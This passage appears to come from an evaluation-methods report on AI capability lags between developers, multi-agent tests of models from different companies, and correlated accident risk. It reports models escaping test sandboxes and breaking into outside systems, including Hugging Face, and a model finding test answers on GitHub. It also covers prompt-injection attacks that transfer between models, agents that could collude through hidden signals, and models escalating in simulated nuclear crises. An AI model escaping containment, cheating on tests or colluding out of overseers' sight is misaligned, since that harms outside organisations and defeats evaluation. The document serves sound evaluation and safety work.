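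The lag between two developers, in months, is the gap between their scores divided by the yearly rate of progress r, times 12:

lag = 12 × (C_leader − C_follower) / r

Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024 (an earlier Epoch estimate was about 15). In September 2026, Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 and Anthropic's newest model at 165. At 14 to 15 points a year, that two-point gap equals about 1.6 to 1.7 months of progress. The top score for models without reasoning rose by 6 points a year, and at that rate the same gap would have equaled four months.

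The error in the scores matters more than the choice between 14 and 15. The strongest models in Epoch's data have 90% intervals of about 3 points either way. If the errors for Astra and Anthropic's model were independent, the 90% interval would run from −2.2 to 6.2 points for the gap and from −1.9 to 5.3 months for the lag. The chance that Anthropic's model was actually better would be about 22%.

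This calculation probably exaggerates the uncertainty. Both models score far above GPT-5, and their scores depend on many of the same hard benchmarks. If Epoch has overestimated how hard those benchmarks are, both scores are too high, and part of the error cancels out in the difference. Epoch's fitting method produces thousands of plausible sets of scores, so an evaluator could subtract one model's score from the other's within each set to get a better interval.

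One rule is to decide first how long a lag would change the decision at hand, and to call two developers "comparable" only if the whole interval for the lag between them falls below that length. This is safer than checking whether the developers' intervals overlap, because bad data also produce wide, overlapping intervals. With the wide interval above, OpenAI and Anthropic were comparable in September for a decision that depends on a six-month lead, but the data were too weak to tell for one that depends on a two-month lead.

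Epoch's data from 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, allow the same calculation for other developers. The last column converts each gap into time at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best released model in the data | ECI (90% interval) | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0.7 |
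| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 (153.5–157.2) | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 6.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were close together, and the other six formed a group about four to six months behind. The order within that group is mostly guesswork because the intervals overlap so much. Even Moonshot's lag could be between one and eight months if the errors are independent.

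An evaluator should also take both scores from the same edition of the index, since adding new results can change the scores of older models. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 in Epoch AI's analysis of the acceleration since 2024 but 153.06 in the September data. That difference alone corresponds to a gap of 0.8 months.

These positions go out of date quickly. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). On a separate index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Claude Fable 5.2 led that index in November with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and Artificial Analysis (2026) put OpenAI second after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Points on this index are not ECI points, so dividing them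 by 14 would not give a lag.

### How often the lead changes hands

GPT-4 held the top ECI score for about a year after its release in March 2023. No later model has held it for nearly as long. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*.

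This count includes changes between models from the same company, so it overstates how often the lead passed between companies. In Epoch AI's September data, only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another. In the other eight, one OpenAI model overtook another. From 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026, OpenAI had the top score on 596 of 635 days, and Google had it on the other 39.

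Many of the changes were also too small to be meaningful. GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8. Frequent changes at the top don't establish that a field is multipolar, because one company could produce them by releasing small improvements often. The size of the gap between companies is better evidence. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other on the paper's original scale. Top scores were rising by 0.55 units a year, so this range was equal to a little over four months of progress.

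### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models need a separate lag estimate because their developers cannot withdraw them or enforce access limits after release. Epoch estimates that open-weight models lag by about four months overall, while AISI put the lag at four to seven months for two Chinese models on cyber tasks.

Estimates like these depend on the day they are made. On 15 July 2026, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's data was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with a score of 152.0. A closed model had first beaten that score in November 2025, nearly eight months earlier. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. Closed models had first beaten that score in March, so the lag fell to 4.4 months. The lag was much shorter in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out about a month after o1, the first model to outscore it.

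Counting back to the first better model requires no assumption about the rate of progress, but tiny differences in score can change the answer. DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro scored 155.18, just above the 155.07 that GPT-5.2 Pro scored in December 2025. The first better model was GPT-5.3 Codex, which set the next record in February, so the lag is about six months. If DeepSeek's model had scored 0.12 points lower, the lag would be eight months. Reporting the results of both methods is a simple way to show how fragile a lag estimate is.

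Developers' own estimates can understate how far behind they are. DeepSeek said the original V4 was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). V4 Pro scored 149.2 on the ECI in April 2026, a score GPT-5 had first beaten eight and a half months earlier. This fits CAISI's finding that V4 Pro was closest to GPT-5.

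Even the ECI may understate the open-weight lag. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. If this raised an open model's score by 2 points, a true lag of 6 months would look like 4.3 months.

### Why one number can mislead

An index of released models can't measure what a company has kept to itself. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, Anthropic's best model in Epoch's data was Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 5.8 points lower. The usual conversion from points to months put Anthropic five months behind. Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and took the lead. The index had overstated the gap because it had no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already announced in April.

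Google's position in September was misleading for a similar reason. Its best recent model in the data was a Flash model, built for speed and low cost, and it scored about the same as Kimi K3. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon was competing for first place on Artificial Analysis' index.

Developers' models also have different strengths. Claude models scored higher than Ho and colleagues' formula predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on GeoBench, which requires a model to interpret images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. Newer results are also mixed. In Anthropic's own figures, which TecAdmin reproduces, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9% on AutomationBench and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%.

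Suppose model A scores 160 in hacking and 150 in biology, while model B scores 150 and 160. Both could have an overall score of 155, which would suggest no lag, even though A would be more than eight months ahead in hacking and B equally far ahead in biology. Someone assessing the danger of cyberattacks should therefore use hacking scores and the rate of progress in hacking. Epoch publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cyber.

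The problem is worst for specialised models. Epoch AI warns that they may get low overall scores despite being very capable in their own field. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers after the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. A general index would be a poor guide to how far ahead OpenAI is at finding such flaws.

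Two models with equal scores can also differ in how much work they can do for the same money. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its index at about 40% of the cost per task, so a fixed budget would cover about two and a half times as many tasks with Astra. Scores may also not reflect usefulness. In *AI #197*, thezvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but less useful in many ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most work. That is one user's impression, but it concerns qualities that benchmarks measure badly.

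The developers are much further apart in computing power. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put America's lead over China at about seven months in April 2026, and its compute at roughly ten times China's. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. OpenAI planned to give its automated research "intern" about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total.

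If compute speeds up research, a small lag can grow. Suppose a follower is 7 points behind a leader that improves by 14 points a year, which is a lag of six months. If the follower improves by only 10 points a year, it will be 11 points behind after a year, or more than nine months at the leader's pace. Benchmark scores from a single day can't show whether a lag is growing, so an evaluator should also report compute and recent rates of progress.

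### How much time withholding a model can buy

Lags make it possible to estimate how long withholding a dangerous model delays public access to its capability. If rival i needs L_i months to reach the same capability and then holds its own model back for H_i months, the time bought is:

T = the smallest value of (L_i + H_i) among all rivals

Withholding a model can delay the release of comparable capabilities for longer than the nearest rival's lag if that rival doesn't release its own model as soon as it can. Suppose one rival will catch up in two months but hold its model back for another six, and a second will catch up in five months and publish the weights at once. The delay would then last five months, but only two if the first rival released its model immediately. Theft of the weights could end the delay sooner.

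The L in this formula is a forecast, but an index shows only how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The follower may take more or less time to cover the same distance. If it is 7 points behind, it will need 8.4 months at 10 points a year and 4.2 months at 20. Withholding a model can itself slow some followers, because they cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot use. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they depend on training this way. American officials accused Moonshot of copying American models by this method, but Transformer points out that it is unknown how much of Kimi K3's ability came from copying.

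The Mythos case shows that the time gained by restraint also depends on what counts as an equivalent release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking ability, in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI relied on refusals and on vetting the users who wanted the most dangerous functions. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, as Transformer reports. Anthropic's restraint gained a few weeks at most if OpenAI's safeguards were weak, but much more time if they were strong. Kimi K3 was still significantly weaker at hacking than the best closed models in July, so attackers who wanted an equally capable open-weight model had to wait at least about three months.

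Meanwhile, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The timing suggests that AI was finding flaws in large numbers, though a disclosed flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix. Suppose a withheld model could find 6,000 serious flaws, and defenders can fix 1,500 a month. Delaying its release by two months would let them fix half the flaws, and four months would let them fix all of them, but if they fixed none, attackers would do the same damage a few months later.

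The developer making this decision usually can't see how capable its rivals' unreleased models are. A lead of 1.7 months on public scores might really be five months, or the rival might already be ahead. An outside assessor with access to several companies' internal models could narrow this range and tell the developer roughly how much time it has, if the rivals agreed to share even that rough estimate.

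## Testing how systems from different developers behave together

The lag estimates come from testing models one at a time, but a group of agents built on different models can fail even if each model works well with copies of itself.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) tested how five models from five companies behave together in a game where six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others put in. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their remaining units with a probability that they know in advance. A fair share is 2 units per round, which brings the pool to exactly 120 if every player contributes it.

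Three models that always reached the target when grouped with their own copies had very different results when mixed with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Six copies of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in all 60 games, while six copies of Qwen never did. Groups that mixed Gemini and Qwen reached it in 13 of 150 games (9%). Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.20 also reached the target in every game with their own copies. Groups that mixed Claude with Qwen reached it in 73% of games, and groups that mixed Grok with Qwen reached it in 93%.

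Most of this happened because Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Gemini contributed almost exactly its fair share, so its groups with Qwen ended just short. Grok contributed so much that the pool was usually full before Qwen stopped. When Grok played with its own copies, the same extra contributions were wasted and left its payoff 80% below the best attainable.

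*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) claims that safety evaluations of single agents cannot predict what emerges when agents interact. That is true of the overall scores here, but a closer look at each model would have given a warning. When Huynh and colleagues had Qwen play with five scripted players who always paid 2, the group missed the target in 47 of 50 games. When Qwen played with five Gemini agents, which play almost the same way as the scripts, the group missed it in 19 of 30. The scripted test correctly predicted that such groups would often fail, but overestimated how often. It is still a practical first check because it needs fewer games, with each model playing one series against the scripts rather than one with every rival.

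### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate, as when two delivery agents each leave a parcel for the other to collect. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is unwanted cooperation in a competitive setting, as when two sellers' agents cooperate to keep prices high.

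Evaluators have to decide before a test whether they want the agents to cooperate. Quickly settling on a common price is a good result if two agents are planning a joint purchase, but a bad one if they are supposed to be competing. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion in simulated markets, lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open problem.

Hammond and colleagues point out that agents that each do what their own users want can still end up in conflict if those users' interests diverge. A developer therefore cannot rule out conflict by making its model serve its user faithfully, and even a very good test of one model's obedience does not measure this risk.

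### Comparing mixed and unmixed groups

The basic design is to run each model with copies of itself and with every other model under the same conditions. The interaction between models A and B is then the mixed score minus the average of the two unmixed scores:

I_AB = S_AB − (S_AA + S_BB) / 2

An interaction of zero means the mixed group did as well as expected from the average. The table shows the interaction for Huynh and colleagues' ten pairs, calculated from the share of games that reached the target.

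| Pair | Average of unmixed scores | Mixed score | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 | 50% | 93% | +43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B | 50% | 73% | +23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.20 | 89% | 95% | +6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna | 89% | 91% | +2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
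| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 99% | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna | 89% | 73% | −16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-235B | 39% | 10% | −29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B | 50% | 9% | −41 |

The ten interactions average about −1 point, so an evaluator who reported only the average would wrongly conclude that mixing makes no difference.

Small interactions can be noise. If the games are independent, the standard error of an interaction is √(SE_AB² + (SE_AA² + SE_BB²)/4). This is about 4.5 points for Claude Haiku and GPT-5.6 Luna, so their interaction of −16 points is probably real. For Gemini and Luna it is 3.5 points, so their interaction of +2 could easily be chance.

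When a group has more agents from one model than another, the baseline should be weighted by the number of agents from each. The weighted baseline for five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent is an 83% success rate, but they succeeded in 11 of 30 games (37%). Five Qwen agents and one Grok agent succeeded 83% of the time, against a baseline of 17%.

Group success can also hide one model's exploitation of another. Within a group in this game, an agent that contributes less always has a higher expected payoff than one that contributes more, unless catastrophe is certain. Groups of Luna and Grok reached the target 95% of the time, but Luna's expected payoff was 14.5 units per seat higher than Grok's. Luna contributed an average of 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents, compared with 19.1 when grouped with five agents of other models. This information would be useful both to a company choosing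 an agent and to a company whose agent makes up the shortfall.

The unmixed score is also a biased baseline, and the direction of the bias depends on the task. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which tested models only with their own copies, found that copies tend to choose the same action. That helps when agents need to match and hurts when they need to differ. Suppose two agents must choose different doors, and model A picks the left door 90% of the time while model B picks it 10% of the time. Two copies of either model succeed 18% of the time, but one of each succeeds 82% of the time. If the agents must pick the same door, these figures swap. The interaction from mixing the two models is therefore +64 points when they must choose different doors and −64 when they must choose the same one.

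A mixed team's performance can sometimes be predicted from how each model performs with its own copies. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Teams made up only of Grok 3 Mini agents averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini agents averaged 11.3. Teams that combined one Grok 3 Mini agent with one to four o4-mini agents scored between the two. This evidence is preliminary and covers one pair of models, but it suggests that same-model averages can be a fair guide when all players share a goal and no single lapse ruins the result.

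### Choosing which groups to test

With n models there are n(n + 1)/2 unordered pairings, including each model paired with itself. Four models therefore have 10 pairings, which are the six mentioned earlier plus four self-pairings. If the two agents have different roles, such as buyer and seller, there are 16 pairings.

If a model can appear more than once in a group, n models can form (n + k − 1)! / (k! (n − 1)!) different groups of k agents. Four models can form 56 groups of five, of which 4 contain one model, 24 contain two, 24 contain three and 4 contain all four. Eight models can form 792. At 42 runs per group, the number calculated earlier for distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 30% one, testing all 56 groups takes 2,352 runs, while testing the 10 possible pairs takes 420. Testing several prompts or scenarios multiplies these totals.

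Even large studies leave out most possible groups. Huynh and colleagues ran 1,500 mixed games, but no group of six included more than two different models. Only 55 of the 210 groups that five models can form fit that description. A failure that requires three different models could not have appeared in their data.

Evaluators can sample groups of agents in proportion to how often each group is likely to occur. If half of all agents use one model, a fifth use each of two others and a tenth use a fourth, then about 97% of random groups of five contain more than one model. Tests that use only copies of one model would cover the remaining 3%. Sampling this way estimates well how often ordinary groups fail, but it can miss a rare and dangerous combination. A combination that makes up 2% of all groups has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 150 draws.

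The evaluator should therefore draw a second, targeted sample to look for the worst groups. A good start is groups of five in which four agents run the same model and one runs a different model. Four models form only twelve such groups, and this kind of swap exposed Gemini's lack of margin. If the one different agent changes the result, the evaluator can try two or three of them, and then add a third model.

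When one of four developers releases a new version, an evaluator has to rerun four of the ten pairings. If each developer updates its model every two months, this will happen about every two weeks. Few evaluators could keep up by hand, so it makes sense to automate a small set of games and save larger studies for pairs whose results change.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear states. Each turn, both leaders signalled an intention and chose a move, without seeing the other's choices. The move did not have to match the signal, and could be anything from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games, six for each pair of different models and one for each model against a copy of itself.

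At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight moves that made a concession, even when it was losing.

The models also misjudged each other. Against its rivals, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight that had one. It usually showed restraint early on, and its opponents came to expect this. In one game, Claude was well ahead one turn before the deadline. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening, because it had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

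Testing GPT-5.2 only against itself could have been falsely reassuring. In a scenario about protecting an alliance, two copies played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations. Against Claude in the same scenario, the fighting passed the threshold for tactical nuclear use. But each result comes from a single game, and Claude's only game against itself used a different scenario, so there is no proper baseline for measuring the effect of pairing the two models.

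The claim about deadlines also rests on a small sample. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the difference between 0 wins in 4 games and 6 wins in 8. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios containing them.

The game's rules also reward aggression. The side that makes the more escalatory move gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ends the game. The profile for one of the two leaders describes him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios include a warning that the opportunity may not come again. Payne replies that the models kept their distinctive styles whichever leader they played. That is reasonable evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show that they would be this aggressive under rules that penalized escalation. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars also came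 from a rule that randomly makes some moves more extreme than the player intended.

### Collusion and markets

There is less evidence on collusion between different developers' models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses "collusion" to mean agents working together to obtain money or sensitive information by deception, which is broader than collusion between competitors. The 2025 edition found that more capable models were much more likely to collaborate successfully in malicious scenarios. It set no risk threshold, on the grounds that model capability is too narrow a basis for judging a risk that also depends on people and society. The finding is about capability and does not show whether agents from several developers collude better or worse than copies of one model.

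A simulated market can measure this. In a Cournot market, the type that *Institutional AI* studies, sellers choose how much to sell and the price falls as the total rises. For example, say that two sellers have no costs and the price is 100 minus the total quantity. If each seller maximises its own profit given what the other sells, each sells 33⅓ units and earns about 1,111. If they act together as a monopoly, each sells 25 and earns 1,250. An evaluator can set the first profit at 0 and the second at 1 on a collusion scale:

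collusion = (average profit − 1,111) / (1,250 − 1,111)

If each agent sells 27 units, each earns 1,242, which gives a score of 0.94. Together they are acting almost as a monopoly would, whether or not they communicated.

A positive interaction in this test means that mixing the models helps them collude. If copies of A score 0.9, copies of B score 0.7 and the mixed pair scores 0.2, the interaction is −0.6 and having two developers in the market protects buyers. Such a result is plausible, since copies tend to reason alike and different models may not, but it needs testing. Evaluators should run the market with and without a channel for messages. If collusion falls without messages, the agents were using them to coordinate. Reading the messages may not reveal this, because agents could hide signals in ordinary-looking text.

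Other tests instead aim to get agents with different interests to cooperate. *CoopEval* (2026) tested several mechanisms meant to sustain cooperation in social dilemmas, where selfish choices leave everyone worse off, and played every model against every other. Some mechanisms worked much better than others in mixed populations. Huynh and colleagues report that cooperation that depends on repeated play weakened when the players differed. A mechanism that works among copies of one model may therefore fail when customers bring agents from other developers.

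### When users copy the most successful agents

The mix of models in a population may change as users switch to whichever model earns most. Huynh and colleagues simulated this by letting agents copy those with higher payoffs. When the population was a single group of six agents, copying favoured Qwen, because the agent that contributes least earns most within a group. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that met in random groups of six, Gemini took over almost completely at the same risk, and its groups always reached the target.

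*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) seems to contradict this. It tested three models in three social dilemmas and found that imitation led larger groups to selfish behaviour and poor outcomes. But it made the groups themselves larger, while Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six and enlarged the population around them. Evaluators should report both sizes, since adding agents can shift the result in either direction.

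### How far the results can be trusted

The largest interactions in Huynh and colleagues' data may depend on a few words in the prompt, which hinted twice at splitting the target equally. In games between copies of the same model, Qwen contributed 34.7 units on average without the hints, instead of 18.4, and its groups reached the target. With that wording, it might no longer have caused groups with Gemini to miss the target. Under another rewording, also tested between copies, Grok contributed 20.6 units instead of 35.1, which would leave little to make up for Qwen's low contributions. All the mixed games used the original prompt. Evaluators should repeat the pairs with the largest positive and negative interactions under several wordings before drawing conclusions about the models.

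The goal given to the agents matters at least as much. In *CoopEval*, every model defected throughout the unmodified dilemmas, while most of Huynh and colleagues' models paid their share even when there was no risk of catastrophe and paying could only lose them money. The two studies used different games, but different stated goals could also produce such a contrast. At zero risk, Claude Haiku paid 18 units under a neutrally worded prompt, but only 0.3 when Huynh and colleagues added that only its own cash payoff mattered. Customers will give their agents many different goals, so a result under one goal is weak evidence of how agents will behave under others.

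Evaluators need to watch the models play, not just question them. When asked which strategy had the higher average payoff at a given risk, Claude Haiku, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly, but in the game they paid nearly the same amount whatever the risk was.

Seat and role assignments can also skew results. Huynh and colleagues kept each model's seats together in a block, so position may have affected some of their results. Assigning seats at random for each game would solve this. When the roles differ, as in a negotiation, each model should play both sides equally often.

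Ten rounds, or even 40 turns, give agents little time to build a reputation, while deployed agents might deal with each other for months. Some failures could disappear as agents learn what to expect from each other, but GPT-5.2's late reversals suggest that a longer history can also mislead an opponent.

The main limitation of these games is that they don't test agents with real permissions. The players could only choose from a list of moves, and their losses were imaginary. A deployed agent may be able to send email, spend money or change software, so it could cause kinds of harm that a payoff table doesn't include. Huynh and colleagues also chose models that companies might plausibly run in large numbers, including non-reasoning versions of Qwen and Grok, so their results may not apply to each developer's strongest model.

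A more realistic test would put agents from several developers into a closed copy of a workplace or market, with the tools and permissions that customers would grant. Evaluators would record task success, money lost, permissions exceeded and how long a human took to notice a problem. An outside assessor with access to several companies' models would be well placed to run the test.

Evaluators need to check such a test's predictions against real use before anyone relies on it, and Hammond and colleagues also call for this kind of study. Evaluators could predict which pairs of systems will fail most often, let a few customers deploy those pairs with low spending limits, and compare the predictions with the logs. If the pairs that failed most in the test also fail most in use, the cheaper simulated test can guide decisions about which combinations to restrict. If they don't, running more simulated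 games won't help, because it would reduce random error without correcting the mismatch with real use.

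## Estimating the risk from all developers together

An assessor can combine several companies' risks only after expressing each one as the probability of the same harm over the same period. The companies' own safety frameworks don't provide these probabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three developers' cyber thresholds. OpenAI's described what a model can do, Google DeepMind's described how much extra harm to expect, and Anthropic had none. Knowing that two models have crossed their developers' thresholds therefore doesn't give an assessor probabilities to combine. METR's Frontier Risk Report considered the risk from four companies, but described it in words rather than as a probability.

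To quantify the risk, an assessor could use the definition of catastrophe in California and New York law, which covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Experts would then use each company's test results, safeguards and past incidents to estimate its yearly chance of causing such a catastrophe. Their estimates will be rough, and the total can differ several-fold depending on how they are combined.

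### Separate and shared causes

If developers have accidents independently of each other, the probability of at least one accident in a year is:

total risk = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is developer i's yearly probability of an accident, and ∏ means multiplying the terms for all developers. If each developer's probability is 1%, the yearly probability of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% with two developers and 4.90% with five.

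Now suppose all the failures come from a single shared cause, such as a flaw in software that all five companies use. Either all five have an accident or none does, so the chance of at least one accident is still 1%.

Most real cases probably lie in between. If s is the yearly probability of a shared cause that affects every developer, and qᵢ is the probability of an accident from developer i's own causes, then:

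total risk = 1 − (1 − s) ∏(1 − qᵢ)

If half of each developer's 1% comes from the shared cause, five developers give about 3.0%.

Dependence lowers the chance of at least one accident, but the average number of accidents stays at one every 20 years, and shared causes make them happen together. The chance that all five developers fail in the same year is one in ten billion if the causes are separate and about one in 200 if half the risk is shared. Five accidents at once could be much worse than five spread over a century, because the same responders have to deal with all of them and customers can't switch to a company that is still working normally. An assessor should therefore report the chance of several simultaneous accidents as well as the chance of at least one. Estimating either requires measuring how closely the developers' failures are linked.

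### How often models make the same mistakes

There have been too few serious AI accidents to measure how often they coincide. Researchers have mostly studied wrong answers to test questions instead.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models also tended to share mistakes when they came from different companies.

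Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend in 130 models. They compared each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and corrected for agreement by chance. The correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, they have covered half of the distance between chance and perfect agreement:

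(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Goel and colleagues' own measure also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each wrong answer. By this measure, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Even a complete list of correlations between pairs of models cannot determine the chance that at least one model fails. For example, suppose three models each fail half the time, and every pair fails together a quarter of the time. All three might fail together in a quarter of cases, or they might never all fail together. Both are possible, but at least one model fails every time in the first case and 75% of the time in the second.

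*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, missed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% represents just 17 problems, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of those problems could also have faulty answer keys, which would cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Still, an assessor who has data on joint failures should use them directly rather than estimate joint failures from pairwise correlations.

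These studies make independence a poor default assumption for accidents that start with a model's mistake. They don't give a value for s, because they measure wrong answers in exams, and whether a mistake causes an accident at a company also depends on how closely people supervise the model and what it has permission to do. A better measurement would give several developers' agents the same realistic tasks and record which harmful failures they share.

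### Attacks that work on several models

Attackers can exploit shared weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents through instructions hidden in material the agents had to read. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

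Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Opus 4.5.

Part of this asymmetry is arithmetic. If 0.5% of attacks beat model A and 5% beat model B, then at most a tenth of the attacks that beat B can also beat A. For two developers, the measured overlap gives the total:

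total risk = p_A + p_B − p_A × P(B fails if A fails)

Suppose an attack has a 0.5% chance of beating model A and a 5% chance of beating model B, and 60% of the attacks that beat A also beat B. The attack then has a 5.2% chance of beating at least one model and a 0.3% chance of beating both. The chance of beating both is 12 times the 0.025% it would be if the results were independent. Every other developer therefore urgently needs to know about an attack that beats the most robust model.

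The transfer rates may be overestimates, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others. Only 44 attacks in the rerun had come from Opus 4.5. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analysed an earlier competition, also reported high transfer between models and warned of correlated failures.

### One contractor, three companies

Developers can also fail together because they share a supplier. In summer 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI broke into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that all three companies had used the same testing contractor, Irregular, which had left its test environments connected to the internet.

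Other incidents that summer had different causes. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026), OpenAI's models also escaped from one of OpenAI's own test environments through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, the firm Frontier Security was testing Moonshot's Kimi K3 when the model found the test's answers on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The test's network rules blocked most of the web, but an exception meant for maintaining software packages left GitHub reachable. In all, the five incidents had three causes, so counting them as five independent failures would overstate how many things went wrong.

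The timing of the disclosures can mislead in the other direction. The companies disclosed their incidents within three weeks, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic went through more than 141,000 old test runs after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident. One company's disclosure can lead others to search their own records, so disclosures may cluster even if the accidents did not.

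An assessor can ask each company for a list of its testing contractors, cloud hosts and important software packages. Any supplier that appears on several lists gets its own shared-cause term, which covers only the companies that use that supplier. Suppose five developers each have a 1% risk, and one contractor accounts for half of that risk at three of them. If the other risks are separate, the total is about 3.9%. Shared research methods belong on the list too, though they are harder to trace. If several developers rely on the same technique to detect deception and it stops working, they may all fail to notice.

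### Using one model to check another

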